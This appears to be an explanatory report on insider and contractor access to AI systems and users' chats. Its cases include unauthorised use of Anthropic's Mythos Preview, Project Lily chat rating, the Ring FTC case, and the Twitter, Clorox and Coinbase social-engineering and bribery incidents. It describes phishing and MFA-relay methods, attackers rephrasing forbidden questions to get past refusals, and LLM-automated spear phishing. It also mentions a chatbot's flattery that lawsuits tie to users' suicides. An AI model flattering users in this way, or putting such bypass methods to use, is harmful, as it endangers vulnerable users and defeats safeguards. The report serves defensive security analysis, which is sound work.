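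Using a model can be enough to do damage, though. thezvi thinks it unlikely that the contractors were interested in biological weapons and worries more about *distillation*, in which someone trains a competing model on another model's answers. Anthropic defines a successful distillation attack as one that collects at least roughly 10,000 transcripts. A program using the key could have collected that many in two weeks at about 700 a day. Traffic on that scale should be easy to find afterwards if the logs are complete. There is no public evidence that the contractors tried distillation.

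### The online group that reached Mythos Preview

Months before Anthropic published this account, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (21 April 2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced the model's limited release, and had used it regularly since. The article cited documents and an unnamed person familiar with the matter.

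SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) gives more of Bloomberg's account. One member of the forum worked for an outside contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group used that person's credentials. They found the model using details from a data breach at Mercor, a start-up that recruits people to train AI. They showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, and Bloomberg's source said they had avoided using the model for hacking.

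The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) describes the forum as a channel on the chat service Discord for people who hunt for news of unreleased models. The group said it was curious. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no evidence that the activity went beyond the vendor, which it did not name. Jungco's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* cites a newspaper as saying it was unclear which vendor was involved.

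Mercor's role is easy to overstate, since the reports don't say that the forum member worked there. The data stolen from Mercor apparently helped the group guess where to look by revealing Anthropic's past practices. If so, a breach at one supplier made it easier to misuse access obtained through a contractor, and Anthropic could have prevented this by not relying on the model's location staying secret.

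Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to 12 named partners and about 40 other organisations. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes David Lindner, a security executive, who thought thousands of people at those firms probably had access, which made a leak almost inevitable. But the reported leak came through a contractor who evaluated models. A list of approved customers is a poor guide to who can reach a model because it leaves out the people who work on the model for its developer.

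Bloomberg's story and Anthropic's August account may describe the same event:

| | Anthropic's August account | Bloomberg's April report |
|---|---|---|
| People involved | A few contractors at data-labelling vendors | A small online group, including a worker at a contractor that evaluates models |
| Means of access | An API key obtained through a flaw in a data platform | The worker's credentials and a guess at the model's location |
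| Time with Mythos Preview | About two weeks | From 7 April until at least 21 April |
| Other models | Yes, outside the contractors' assigned work | Yes, unreleased ones, according to the source |
| Discovery | An outside tip in April | Bloomberg's source |

It is unclear whether the two reported incidents are one event. The timing fits well, since 7 to 21 April is exactly two weeks and the tip could have been a journalist's request for comment. The methods fit less well, although "credentials" could loosely describe an API key, and one vendor might both label data and evaluate models. None of these accounts connects the two incidents, and The Next Web, which covered both, did not link them in August.

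How serious the incident looks depends on whether there was one event or two. If there was one, Anthropic's phrase "a few contractors" omits people with no connection to any vendor who were also using the model. If there were two, vendors' staff twice gave unauthorised people access to Mythos Preview, or gained unauthorised access themselves, within about a month of its announcement.

### How much comfort to take

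Reassuringly, nobody stole the weights or reached customers' conversations in either failure. Theft of the weights would have been permanent, whereas a company can cancel a key. Anthropic also responded quickly to the tip, within 90 minutes.

But those 90 minutes began when someone outside the company reported the problem, and by then the access path had been open for weeks. The classifier gap lasted eleven months and persisted through a formal assessment of the risk the classifiers were meant to reduce. Anthropic was good at closing holes it knew about but much worse at finding them on platforms where most users worked for other organizations. Quick containment doesn't make up for that, because someone with bad intentions can do harm in the weeks before anyone notices.

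Luck also seems to have played a large part in the outcome. If Bloomberg's source is right, the people who reached one of the world's most capable hacking tools were hobbyists who wanted to see an unreleased model. The group gave a journalist a demonstration, but criminals could have used the same route and would have kept it secret.

Anthropic deserves credit for publishing all this, because a company that admits to a gap looks worse than one that stays silent or has never looked. thezvi points out that the company disclosed a good deal that it did not have to. Anthropic says it described these failures partly so that other developers would check for the same ones. In August 2026, The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Other companies also use outside contractors for feedback and testing, so Anthropic is probably not the only one to have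 left an internal setting on in the wrong place.

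## Reading users' conversations

Many raters judge answers to real users' questions, so they have to read what those users wrote. Other staff read conversations that software has flagged as possible rule violations. Users can usually opt out of having their chats rated, but not out of having flagged chats investigated.

### How a chat reaches a rater

OpenAI pays hundreds of outside contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies, in a programme it calls Project Lily. Cox (2026) revealed the programme in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, published on the news site 404 Media on 14 September 2026, using leaked internal documents and real users' prompts.

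Suppose the woman who asked about ibuprofen has a personal ChatGPT account and has never changed its settings. OpenAI may use her conversation to improve its models, so it may pick the conversation for a contractor to rate. OpenAI first runs the conversation through a model called Privacy Filter to strip out personal information, and the contractor doesn't see her username. But according to Constantin's *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (2026), OpenAI warns in its description of the filter that it can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when it has little context. OpenAI also acknowledged to 404 Media that sensitive details can get through.

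The contractor may see the whole conversation. A summary of what ChatGPT has stored about the user appears above it, and sometimes shows what the user has used ChatGPT for before and what part of the world they may live in. A contractor rating an answer about painkillers could learn from the summary that the user has also been asking about divorce.

The contractor then marks the answer against written guidelines. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), which relays 404 Media's findings, reviewers look for condescension, flattery, emojis, "AI-speak" and replies in which the chatbot poses as a person. One reviewer called the work "very rote" and said the instructions kept changing and often contradicted each other.

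If the woman later deletes the chat, OpenAI removes it from its systems within 30 days, unless the company has already removed her identity from the chat and unlinked it from her account. This exception may well cover a chat prepared for raters, and OpenAI gives no time limit for keeping such copies.

She could have opted out of all this by turning off model training, though OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that this applies only to new conversations. She could also have used a temporary chat, which OpenAI doesn't train on. But OpenAI's explanation never mentions human readers, so she might have thought she was only deciding whether her conversations could be used to train a model.

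404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats. The company didn't answer until after the article had appeared, when it pointed to a help page. In *Project Lily*, Cornelißen (2026) reports searching OpenAI's explanation of training and its European privacy policy the next day and finding no explicit statement. But a June 2026 copy of OpenAI's *Data usage for consumer services FAQ* already listed improving models among the reasons why staff and outside providers may read content, so OpenAI had disclosed the practice, though in a place where few people would look. Two users have since filed a proposed class action accusing the company of misleading them about their privacy, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

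Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it also uses human review to improve its models. Constantin reports that it does so only for users who have switched the setting on. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company may keep these chats in de-identified form for up to five years. Deleting a chat keeps it out of future training but can't remove it from models already trained on it. Anthropic also keeps the data attached to a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for five years and may use it even if the user has refused training. Someone who clicks thumbs-down on a bad answer about her medication may not realise that this shares the answer with Anthropic.

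### How a chat reaches an investigator

An enforcement reviewer may have to suspend an account, so the company has to keep each flagged chat linked to its owner. Anthropic keeps flagged consumer chats for up to two years and their classifier scores for up to seven. An automated flag alone starts these periods, and Anthropic mentions no exception for chats that a reviewer later clears. A nurse whose question about overdoses sets off a classifier could have her chat kept on file for two years.

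Users can't opt out of this. Besides training its safety models on flagged chats, Anthropic may use them to "advance AI safety research", according to a clause of its privacy policy reproduced by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. OpenAI may keep a deleted chat for security or legal reasons and doesn't state a maximum period. It may also keep a temporary chat for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

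Anthropic has made more detailed promises to some business customers. In June 2026 it began keeping their exchanges with its most capable models for 30 days, although it had previously agreed to keep nothing. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says its staff can't read this material by default. A small set of approved reviewers can open flagged content, and a log they can't alter records every access. These promises apply only to organisations that previously had zero retention, so private users can't assume their chats get the same treatment.

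The people who rate chats may work separately from the people who investigate them. Tech Times UK reports that Project Lily is separate from the OpenAI teams that look for threats of harm or self-harm. A rater who opens a message from someone in crisis is therefore judging the tone of the reply, and can't contact the user because the username is hidden.

### Meta's chatbot contractors

In August 2025 Business Insider published interviews with four contract workers who had reviewed conversations with Meta's chatbots. They had found the work through Alignerr and Outlier, which recruit people to train AI. *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information* (Smith, 2025) summarises their accounts. The workers described seeing real names, phone numbers, email addresses, selfies and explicit photos from people who often wrote to the chatbot as if to a friend or a lover.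 They said that unredacted personal data was more common in Meta's projects than in similar work for other companies. Four people's accounts can't establish that, although the workers were better placed than most to make the comparison.

Meta replied that it limits what contractors see and has rules for handling any personal information they come across, but said that contractors on personalisation projects may see certain personal information as part of the job. Some of the exposure at Meta was therefore intended, whereas OpenAI describes the details that reach its contractors as failures of its filter.

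The difference is smaller than it looks, because OpenAI's contractors also get the memory summary. A rater can't judge whether an answer suits a particular user without knowing something about that user. As companies personalize chatbots further, they will have more reason to show raters personal information, even if their filters improve.

This practice predates chatbots. Smith recalls press reports from 2019 that contractors for Apple heard sensitive recordings from its assistant Siri, and that Amazon had thousands of people transcribing clips from Alexa. Contractors also move between clients. A freelancer on Outlier told Nieman Lab that she rated real, anonymised chats from products such as Meta AI and ChatGPT, mostly for $17 to $20 an hour. If a user switches chatbots over privacy concerns, the same contractor could still read their conversations.

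The OECD keeps a public record of harm involving AI. Its entry *Meta AI Chatbot Training Exposes User Data to Contractors* (2025) classifies the case as an incident, meaning that harm has occurred, on the ground that exposing such data to contractors violates privacy in itself. This view is stricter than that of the companies, which treat reading conversations as acceptable if the contractor has permission and doesn't misuse what they learn.

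### Why removing names is not enough

A filter can recognise a phone number by its format, but it is much worse at detecting facts that identify a person only when combined.

A woman in a town with 20,000 ChatGPT users might mention that she is a midwife, that she has twins and that her husband has just lost his job at the sawmill. If one user in 1,000 is a midwife, the town has about 20 users who are midwives. If one in 50 has twins, the expected number who fit both facts is 0.4, and if one in 100 has a husband who was laid off from the sawmill, the expected number who fit all three is 0.004. A user who does fit all three is therefore almost certainly the only one in town. These rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that the facts are unrelated, but other plausible numbers would give a similar result.

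Even if she is the only match, a reader may not know who she is. A contractor from the same town might recognise her at once, but one on another continent would have to search for her, and few would bother. The conversation also mentions her husband, who never had a setting to change.

Long conversations contain more of these facts, and the memory summary adds others from earlier chats. Short conversations give the filter less context for determining whether "Jordan" refers to a country or a colleague.

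Even a very good filter misses a lot at this scale. Suppose 5 per cent of a million sampled conversations contain identifying details, and the filter fully cleans 99 per cent of those 50,000. That leaves 500 conversations that still identify someone, an average of one for each contractor if 500 contractors share the work.

This calculation counts conversations, but companies may instead measure how many individual details a filter catches. If each of the 50,000 conversations contains ten identifying details and the filter has a 99 per cent chance of catching each one, the chance that a conversation keeps at least one is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10 per cent. About 4,800 conversations would then reach readers with an identifying detail still in them. Neither figure includes people like the midwife, who gave no name for the filter to remove.

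### What happened at Ring

The reports about OpenAI and Meta describe what contractors could see while doing their jobs. A case against Ring, which sells internet-connected home cameras, shows what some staff do with access they don't need. In 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection agency, sued Ring, which Amazon had bought in 2018. Ring settled without admitting the allegations. A spokesperson quoted by The Hill denied that Ring had broken the law and said it had dealt with the problems years before the FTC's inquiry.

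According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2023), until September 2017 every Ring employee and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine could watch every customer's videos, whatever their job. Until July 2017, they could also download and share the recordings freely. Many customers had put the cameras in bedrooms and children's rooms.

Between June and August 2017, one employee watched thousands of recordings from the cameras of at least 81 women, often for an hour or more a day. He picked out cameras with names such as "Master Bedroom". When a colleague reported him, her supervisor first told her it was normal for an engineer to look at so many accounts. The supervisor escalated the report only after noticing that he watched only "pretty girls".

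Ring then required customer service agents to get a customer's consent before watching a video, but left hundreds of other people with full access. In January 2018 an employee used a colleague's email address to find her camera and watch her recordings. The next month, Ring limited engineers to videos they had a business need to see. The same month, a contractor in Ukraine built an unauthorised route into Ring's systems to try to reach customers' videos. In May 2018 another employee gave a customer's ex-husband information about her recordings.

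Ring's systems detected none of these cases, and each became known only because somebody reported it, although the company had given staff no security training before May 2018. The known cases are a minimum because, the FTC argues, Ring had no basic monitoring before February 2019 and so can't know how often such abuse occurred.

The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2023) required Ring to pay $5.8 million. The FTC later refunded customers more than $5.6 million in 117,044 payments of about $48 each. Ring also had to delete recordings that staff had reviewed for research before March 2018, along with any algorithms developed from them unless that was technically impossible. For twenty years, Ring must log every time someone opens a customer's recording, check each year who still needs access, and pay for regular outside assessments.

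The order also allows staff to review a private recording without the customer's express consent only to meet a legal demand, defend the company's legal rights, investigate suspected crime or prevent harm. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count as express consent. The order binds only Ring. If its rules applied to chatbots, they would still allow most investigations of dangerous users, but OpenAI would need each user's express consent before giving a chat to Project Lily.

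Project Lily is better designed than Ring's early system in one important way, because contractors who can't see usernames can't look up a colleague or an ex-wife. Support agents and enforcement reviewers work with named accounts, so they are closer to Ring's staff. OpenAI also says it monitors and logs all access to users' content, which Ring did not do. But a log is less useful when the job is to read private conversations, since a rater who lingers over an intimate chat out of curiosity leaves the same record as one who is being thorough.

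Hiding usernames doesn't stop people from copying the conversations they read. 404 Media saw real ChatGPT prompts, so somebody had shown users' words to an outsider. That person exposed a practice the public had good reason to know about, but the same access would have let someone sell the prompts to criminals.

### What human readers are for

The strongest reason to let people read chats is that some answers do serious harm. Plaintiffs in several lawsuits blame users' suicides partly on an earlier ChatGPT model's excessive flattery, and Project Lily's contractors were training the chatbot to flatter less. Users' ratings are a poor substitute for this work because someone who enjoys flattery will probably click thumbs-up.

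Companies also want to catch dangerous users, some of whom can be detected only from a pattern across many requests. Anthropic describes an attacker who sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden question, hoping one will work. This is a good argument for keeping chats for a while and analysing them together, but a weaker one for having employees read them, since software is much better at comparing hundreds of near-identical messages.

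The people who check the software's conclusions are harder to replace. Suppose 100 of ten million chats are dangerous, and a classifier catches 95 of them but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. It flags about 10,100 chats, more than 99 per cent of them innocent. If the company suspended every flagged account automatically, it could punish some 10,000 people who had done nothing wrong. Having staff read every flagged chat first would protect those people from suspension, but it would also expose their private conversations to staff.

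### How much could be done with less reading

A company can reduce this exposure by having a stronger model check the flagged chats before staff do. If that model cleared 98 per cent of the innocent chats and kept 95 per cent of the dangerous ones, staff would read about 290 chats instead of 10,100 and miss about five more dangerous ones. Anthropic's search for weapons requests on its feedback platforms worked roughly like this, and staff read only 92 transcripts. Staff still have to read a few of the cleared chats to find out what the model misses.

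Clio, a tool that Anthropic described in 2024, goes further by letting the company study how people use Claude without analysts reading individual chats. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Clio then groups similar summaries, and a model describes each group. Clio discards groups that come from too few users. An analyst might learn that many people ask about painkillers and blood pressure, but wouldn't see the woman's question.

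Such summaries could replace much of the reading that companies do to find out what users want and where answers go wrong. They are less useful for catching a lone attacker, because the rule that hides small groups to protect privacy would hide him too. An investigator needs summaries that omit that rule and can be traced back to an account, which restores much of the exposure. Raters can't work from summaries either, since a summary of a condescending reply may not sound condescending.

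For rating, asking users for permission is probably the best way to reduce exposure. In early 2018 Ring began limiting its research to videos that customers had posted publicly, or for which employees, contractors and their friends and family had given written consent. A chatbot company could ask users in one plain sentence whether people may read their chats. Google's Gemini already tells users that humans review some saved chats, so plain wording is possible. However, people in distress may be the least likely to agree, and flattery does the most damage in their conversations. A company could partly make up for this by paying people to write realistic conversations about a crisis. It could also leave out the memory summary whenever a contractor isn't judging personalisation, with almost no downside.

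Companies can also keep less data. When Anthropic introduced its 30-day retention rule for businesses, many customers in regulated industries couldn't use the new models. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that the company changed the rule within three months, after discussions with more than 100 business customers. Its new system stores the monitoring data in cloud storage that the customer controls, and the customer decides who reviews flagged activity. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the new storage will arrive in phases from autumn 2026, and some customers are allowed zero retention in the meantime. OpenAI has announced a system with a similar aim.

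Private users have no such option. One practical reason is that a user planning a crime would then control the evidence. But private users also lack a bank's bargaining power, and their chats may well be more intimate.

The longer a company keeps conversations, the more people may eventually read them. In November 2025 the New York Times was demanding 20 million ChatGPT conversations from OpenAI, which it could not have done if OpenAI no longer had them. OpenAI objected publicly in *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025), which described users' chats and files as "among the most sensitive information in your digital life".

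## How outsiders deceive, bribe and recruit support staff

People who want to read a customer's chats or take over an account can get in through a support agent instead of breaking into the company's computers, if an agent will let them. Support agents can already restore access to accounts and open records, and their job is to do this quickly for strangers, nearly all of whom are honest. Suppose one in 2,000 people who ask for a password reset is an impostor. An agent who handles 20 resets a day would meet an impostor about once every 100 working days and would probably never hear what happened afterwards, while the agent's manager hears from honest customers who found the security questions tiresome.

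Many agents also earn low wages at outside firms. Menn, Paul and Satter (2020) report in *Sources Say More Than 1,000 People at Twitter Had Ability to Aid* that security experts see such staff as a constant worry for companies with many users.

An outsider can trick support staff, pay them or, in the case of a foreign government, cultivate them over months. Most of the well-documented cases happened at Twitter, Clorox and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. None of these was an AI company at the time, so the cases show only what similar access has allowed elsewhere. The few AI cases are a 2025 breach at one of OpenAI's suppliers and an online group's reported use of a contractor's credentials to gain access to Mythos Preview.

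### The phone calls to Twitter

In July 2020 a 17-year-old and his accomplices took over the Twitter accounts of Barack Obama, Joe Biden, Elon Musk and many others. New York's Department of Financial Services investigated because the hackers also hijacked the accounts of several cryptocurrency companies it regulates.

The hackers phoned Twitter employees and claimed to be from the company's IT help desk, calling about a problem with the VPN, the encrypted connection that staff used to reach Twitter's network from home. Employees had been having real VPN trouble since the switch to remote work in March, according to a summary of the regulator's report by the law firm Epstein Becker Green. The hackers had also looked up employees' job titles and learned the basics of how Twitter was organised.

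The hackers directed each employee to a copy of Twitter's VPN login page at a very similar web address. As the employee typed a username and password there, the hackers entered them into the real page, which sent a confirmation request to the employee's phone. Some employees approved the request because they thought they were logging in. These requests are meant to stop a thief who has only a password, but they don't help if the thief can persuade the employee to approve them. Cooley (2020), in *Superintendent Linda Lacewell Announces Release of New York State Department of Financial*, reports that four employees gave up their login details.

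The first employee fooled by the hackers who broke into Twitter in 2020 had no control over users' accounts. But the hackers used that person's login to get into Twitter's internal website, where they found out which colleagues had the right tools, and they phoned those colleagues next. Twitter (2020) confirmed this sequence. A company that trains only its most powerful staff to resist such calls would therefore leave attackers an easier way in.

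On the morning of 15 July the hackers went after short usernames, which collectors buy and sell. At about 2 PM they started posting from celebrities' accounts, promising to double any bitcoin that people sent. They targeted 130 accounts, posted from 45, opened the private messages of 36 and downloaded the stored data of seven. Victims lost about $118,000. Coinbase and other exchanges quickly blocked transfers to the scammers, which may have prevented larger losses.

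In 2017 someone familiar with Twitter's permissions told reporters that contractors with these tools could not "become the user", meaning read private messages or post in the user's name (BuzzFeed News' *This Is The Man Who Deactivated The President's Twitter Account*). The hackers later got around that limit by resetting the password and logging in normally, which shows that anyone who can reset a password can in effect do everything the user can.

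CPO Magazine's *July Twitter Hack Began With Stolen VPN Credentials* reports that the attackers made 52 further requests for accounts' stored data, but Twitter denied them all because its policy was to verify such requests by hand.

The regulator found that Twitter had lacked a chief information security officer since December 2019 and had added no significant safeguards when staff began working from home. It also found that Twitter protected the account tools with nothing stronger than confirmation by phone. The regulator thought that physical security keys, or requiring a second employee to approve the most sensitive changes, could have prevented the takeovers.

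Twitter said it strictly limited access to these tools and granted it only for valid business reasons. Two former employees told Menn and colleagues that more than 1,000 employees and contractors had access earlier in 2020. It is hard to call that strictly limited, even for a company that needs a lot of support staff to serve hundreds of millions of users.

The number matters because a caller needs only a few successes. If each employee has a 2 per cent chance of believing the story and the hackers phone 100 of them, the chance that at least one believes it is 87 per cent. But employees who don't believe the story can still disrupt the attack by reporting the call. Twitter first learned of the attack from such reports, on its second day. It had shut the hackers out by 8:41 PM, more than six hours after the scam posts began.

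The regulator was arguing for new oversight of social media companies, so it had a reason to stress how easy the hack was. CyberScoop's *New York regulator faults Twitter for lax security measures* quotes it as calling the ease "surprising". Twitter described the same main steps, though, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, told investors that the company had fallen behind in protecting its staff against deception and in restricting its tools.

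The sum stolen is a poor measure of what the access was worth. In 2013, after someone hijacked the Associated Press's account and falsely posted about an attack on the White House, the S&P 500 lost $136.5 billion within moments. A hijacked chatbot account has no audience, so it would be useless for moving markets, but it contains the owner's past conversations, and those of a politician or chief executive might well be worth more than $118,000.

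### Deceiving a supplier's staff

On 11 August 2023, if the transcripts in a lawsuit are accurate, a criminal got into the network of Clorox, the household products maker, by simply phoning its help desk and asking for a password. Cognizant, an outsourcing firm, had run the help desk since 2013, and Clorox employees called it when they needed a new password. The caller told an agent, "I don't have a password, so I can't connect," and the agent replied, "let me provide the password to you" (Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025)).

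Clorox sued Cognizant in July 2025. It says it had told Cognizant never to reset anyone's login without verifying their identity, and that the agents didn't even ask for an employee number or a manager's name. Clorox is demanding $380 million, including $49 million for direct repair costs, and says the attack paralysed its business. The Record reports that Clorox has recovered $100 million from insurers.

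Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for "a narrow scope of help desk services", which it had reasonably performed. It also called Clorox's cybersecurity inept, according to CPO Magazine. The transcripts are partial, and Clorox chose them. Even so, both companies may have a point, since an agent shouldn't give a password to an unverified caller and that mistake alone shouldn't bring down a well-defended network. An AI company that outsources its support could easily have the same argument with its contractor after a breach.

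A much milder case affected OpenAI. In November 2025 an attacker sent fraudulent text messages to get into Mixpanel, an analytics company that OpenAI used to study activity on its API website. Jungco (2025) reports in *OpenAI Confirms Data Exposure After Mixpanel Breach* that the stolen data included customers' names and email addresses. The attacker did not get into OpenAI's own systems or obtain any chats.

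Mixpanel discovered the intrusion on 9 November but did not give OpenAI the affected data until 25 November, according to Techzine's *OpenAI sees API data breach via Mixpanel hack*. OpenAI published a notice the next day and stopped using Mixpanel. OpenAI's customers therefore went more than two weeks without a warning, mostly because of Mixpanel's delay.

Techzine also reported that the incident did not affect ChatGPT users. On 19 December OpenAI corrected its notice, *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), to say that the incident had affected a limited number of ChatGPT users, including some who had submitted help-centre tickets. OpenAI said it had already notified these users. Those who submitted tickets are good targets for a second deception, because someone who has recently asked OpenAI for help is less likely to suspect an email that appears to come from its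 support team.

### What AI adds to the deception

Language models make it easier to tailor a lie to one person. In late 2024 Heiding, Lermen and colleagues tested this on 101 people in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. Without human help, a model looked up each recipient online and wrote them a personal email, and 54 per cent of those recipients clicked the link. The click rate was also 54 per cent for emails written by human experts, and 12 per cent for generic phishing emails.

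The four groups had 101 people in total, only about 25 each, so the model and the experts could easily differ by 20 points in either direction despite their tie. The advantage over generic emails is too large to be due to sampling chance. A click is also only the first step, since the Twitter employees had to enter a password and approve a login too.

In an older experiment, from 2023, Mai, Bray and colleagues played real and machine-made speech to 529 people, who recognised the fakes 73 per cent of the time. Hearing examples of fakes first helped only slightly. Unlike a busy support agent, these listeners knew that some of the voices were fake. Both experiments also used models that are now badly out of date, so their results probably understate what an attacker can do today.

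Neither experiment tested support staff at work, however, and cloned voices may matter less in support work than the results suggest. An agent at an outsourced help desk has usually never heard the real employee speak, so the agent can't compare the two voices. The Twitter hackers didn't need to imitate anyone in particular. A cloned voice is more useful against someone who knows the speaker, such as an executive's assistant.

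The number of calls software can make is probably a larger danger to support desks than how convincing each call is. A person can make perhaps a few dozen convincing calls a day, while software can make thousands, in any language and at any hour. Even if each call were no more convincing than before, more calls would make at least one success more likely. More agents would also notice something odd, but that helps only if they report it and somebody acts quickly.

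### Bribery at Coinbase's support desk

Outsiders who bribe a support agent don't need to deceive them. Nick Bax, an analyst who works against phone-number hijacking, told Menn and colleagues that he had seen criminals on online forums call cooperative Twitter employees "plugs" or "reps" as far back as 2017. Five years after the Twitter hack, Coinbase suffered a much more expensive case.

On 11 May 2025 someone emailed Coinbase, claiming to have internal documents and information about customers' accounts. Four days later, Reuters (2025) reported Coinbase's explanation that hackers had paid several contractors and employees in support jobs outside the United States to collect the information, and that the company had fired those involved. Much of the resulting litigation concerns agents in India employed by TaskUs. TaskUs also handles some of OpenAI's customer support, but the allegations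 do not concern that work.

The bribed agents copied the records of more than 69,000 customers. The records included names, addresses and emails, but no passwords. A Coinbase notice to one customer listed the last four digits of social security numbers, bank account identifiers and transactions among the data that might have leaked. The criminals didn't need passwords, because a caller who can recite such details sounds like a real Coinbase employee and can persuade the customer to move money to a "safe" account.

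Coinbase refused to pay the $20 million that the criminals demanded. Fortune (2025) reported Coinbase's estimate that repairs and reimbursements would cost between $180 million and $400 million, or roughly $2,600 to $5,800 for each affected customer. Refusing was not necessarily a mistake, because the criminals could have taken the money and kept a copy of the data, and Coinbase would still have had to reimburse the customers they had already tricked.

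A theft of this size may be hard to notice from day to day. If ten agents had copied records on 100 working days, each would have needed to copy only 69 a day, which is perhaps as many as a busy agent opens anyway. An alarm based on the number of records opened might never have gone off, but one that checked whether each customer had asked for help would have had a better chance of catching the theft.

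Customers suing Coinbase say it knew about the breach in January 2025, while Coinbase says it found out in May, according to Blockworks' *Coinbase data breach victims mull legal strategy*.

| Date | Event | Source of the account |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | The breach takes place | Coinbase |
| January 2025 | Coinbase learns of it | Customers' lawyers; Coinbase disputes this |
| 10 February 2025 | TaskUs dismisses the human resources team investigating it | Customers' lawyers |
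| 11 May 2025 | Coinbase receives the extortion email | Coinbase |
| 15 May 2025 | Coinbase tells the public | Regulatory filing |
| 30 May 2025 | Date of Coinbase's notice to a customer who later won damages | Arbitrator |

Both sides could be partly right about January. A company can catch and fire a few agents for opening records they don't need, and not realise until the ransom demand that one buyer was paying them all. But a warning could have helped customers as soon as Coinbase knew that anyone was copying records, whoever the buyer was. By either account, criminals had about five months to use the data before the public heard about it.

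The customers' lawyers make the most serious claims about TaskUs. In September 2025 they amended their complaint to identify a TaskUs employee as a key conspirator (Infosecurity Magazine's *TaskUs Employees Behind Coinbase Breach, US Court Filing Alleges*). They also called the dismissal of the human resources team part of "a pattern of concealment" (Fortune, 2025), and they point to a 2022 lawsuit that accused TaskUs employees of stealing data on customers of Ledger, another cryptocurrency company. TaskUs asked the court to dismiss the customers' case.

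None of this is proven. The lawyers have a reason to focus on TaskUs, because Coinbase's user agreement contains an arbitration clause that can keep customers from suing Coinbase in court. Their account may still be true, but this incentive affects whom they blame.

In December 2025 an arbitrator ruled against Coinbase in a case brought by a customer who had lost money when someone took over his account (Ruffalo, 2025). Coinbase could offer no evidence to rebut his claim that he was a victim of the same kind of theft by TaskUs staff. According to MDF Law's *Coinbase Ordered to Pay $618,000 After Cyberattack Linked to Data Breach*, the arbitrator held that Coinbase had "utterly failed in its duty" to keep customers' information private. He particularly criticised Coinbase for showing account balances to outsourced staff, because the balances let insiders pick out the most lucrative targets.

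The award decided what Coinbase owed one customer, not what TaskUs's managers knew or hid, and it rests partly on Coinbase's inability to produce evidence. Its criticism about balances is still useful to other companies, because an agent can usually help a customer log in without seeing their balance. A chatbot company's agent can likewise fix a billing problem without reading the customer's chats.

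Criminal enforcement has moved slowly. In late December 2025, Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, announced the arrest of a former support agent in India (Bloomberg's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025)). The arrest came at least seven months after Coinbase had fired the agents it held responsible, and it does not establish that the former agent is guilty.

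Judge Edgardo Ramos in New York is handling the American lawsuits together (Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation, *In re*). In September 2025 a judge in Manhattan said TaskUs would be a "major participant" in the litigation (Brush, 2025, *Coinbase Vendor Called 'Major' Cog In 'Insider Bribery' MDL*). The phrase describes the company's role in the case, not its guilt. In January 2026 the panel that groups such cases was still adding lawsuits for joint pretrial work (Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation, *Transfer Order*), so a judgment on TaskUs's conduct was not imminent.

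### Twitter staff and the Saudi royal court

The criminals who targeted Coinbase wanted records they could make money from. A government may instead want to know who is behind an anonymous account, and it can wait for the information. The best-documented example involves two Twitter employees, Ahmad Abouammo and Ali Alzabarah.

Twitter hired Abouammo in 2013 to look after influential users in the Middle East and North Africa. An appeals court opinion reprinted in the US Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2026) describes what followed. In June 2014 he arranged a tour of Twitter's offices for a group of Saudis and met Bader Binasaker, a close associate of Mohammed bin Salman, now the crown prince. Binasaker asked him to help verify the prince's account, and one of Binasaker's contacts later asked him to deal with an impostor. Handling such requests was a normal part of his job.

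In December 2014 the two men met in London. Binasaker gave Abouammo a luxury watch, which he later tried to sell for $42,000, and they discussed an anonymous account that accused the Saudi royal family of corruption. Binasaker then emailed him a file on the account. Abouammo repeatedly looked up the account in Profile Viewer, an internal tool that showed users' email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, which can help locate someone. In February 2015 Binasaker sent $100,000 to a Lebanese bank account that Abouammo had opened in his father's name. He sent another $200,000 after Abouammo left the company.

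The early requests were so ordinary that it is hard to say when a conscientious employee would have stopped, but the gift of the watch is probably the best candidate. Twitter required staff to report gifts from people who had business with the company, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Twitter Employee Sentenced to 42 Months in Federal Prison*. A gift rule gives an employee a reason to refuse before anyone asks for something worse.

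Abouammo also introduced Alzabarah to his Saudi contacts. Alzabarah's job was to keep the site running, and he had no business reason to open individual accounts, though he may have kept permission to use Profile Viewer from earlier. The FBI complaint quoted in Techdirt's *Insider Threats* (2019) accuses him of opening the data of more than 6,000 users between 21 May and 18 November 2015, an average of about 33 a day.

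Counting lookups by job title would have exposed Alzabarah within days but missed Abouammo, who looked at only a few accounts and whose job involved helping well-known users in the region. To catch him, someone would have had to ask why he kept returning to one critic's account.

Twitter eventually questioned Alzabarah. He left the United States the next day, resigned by email on the way and found work in Saudi Arabia that benefited the kingdom, according to the US Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged*. He has never stood trial, so the charges against him remain unproven.

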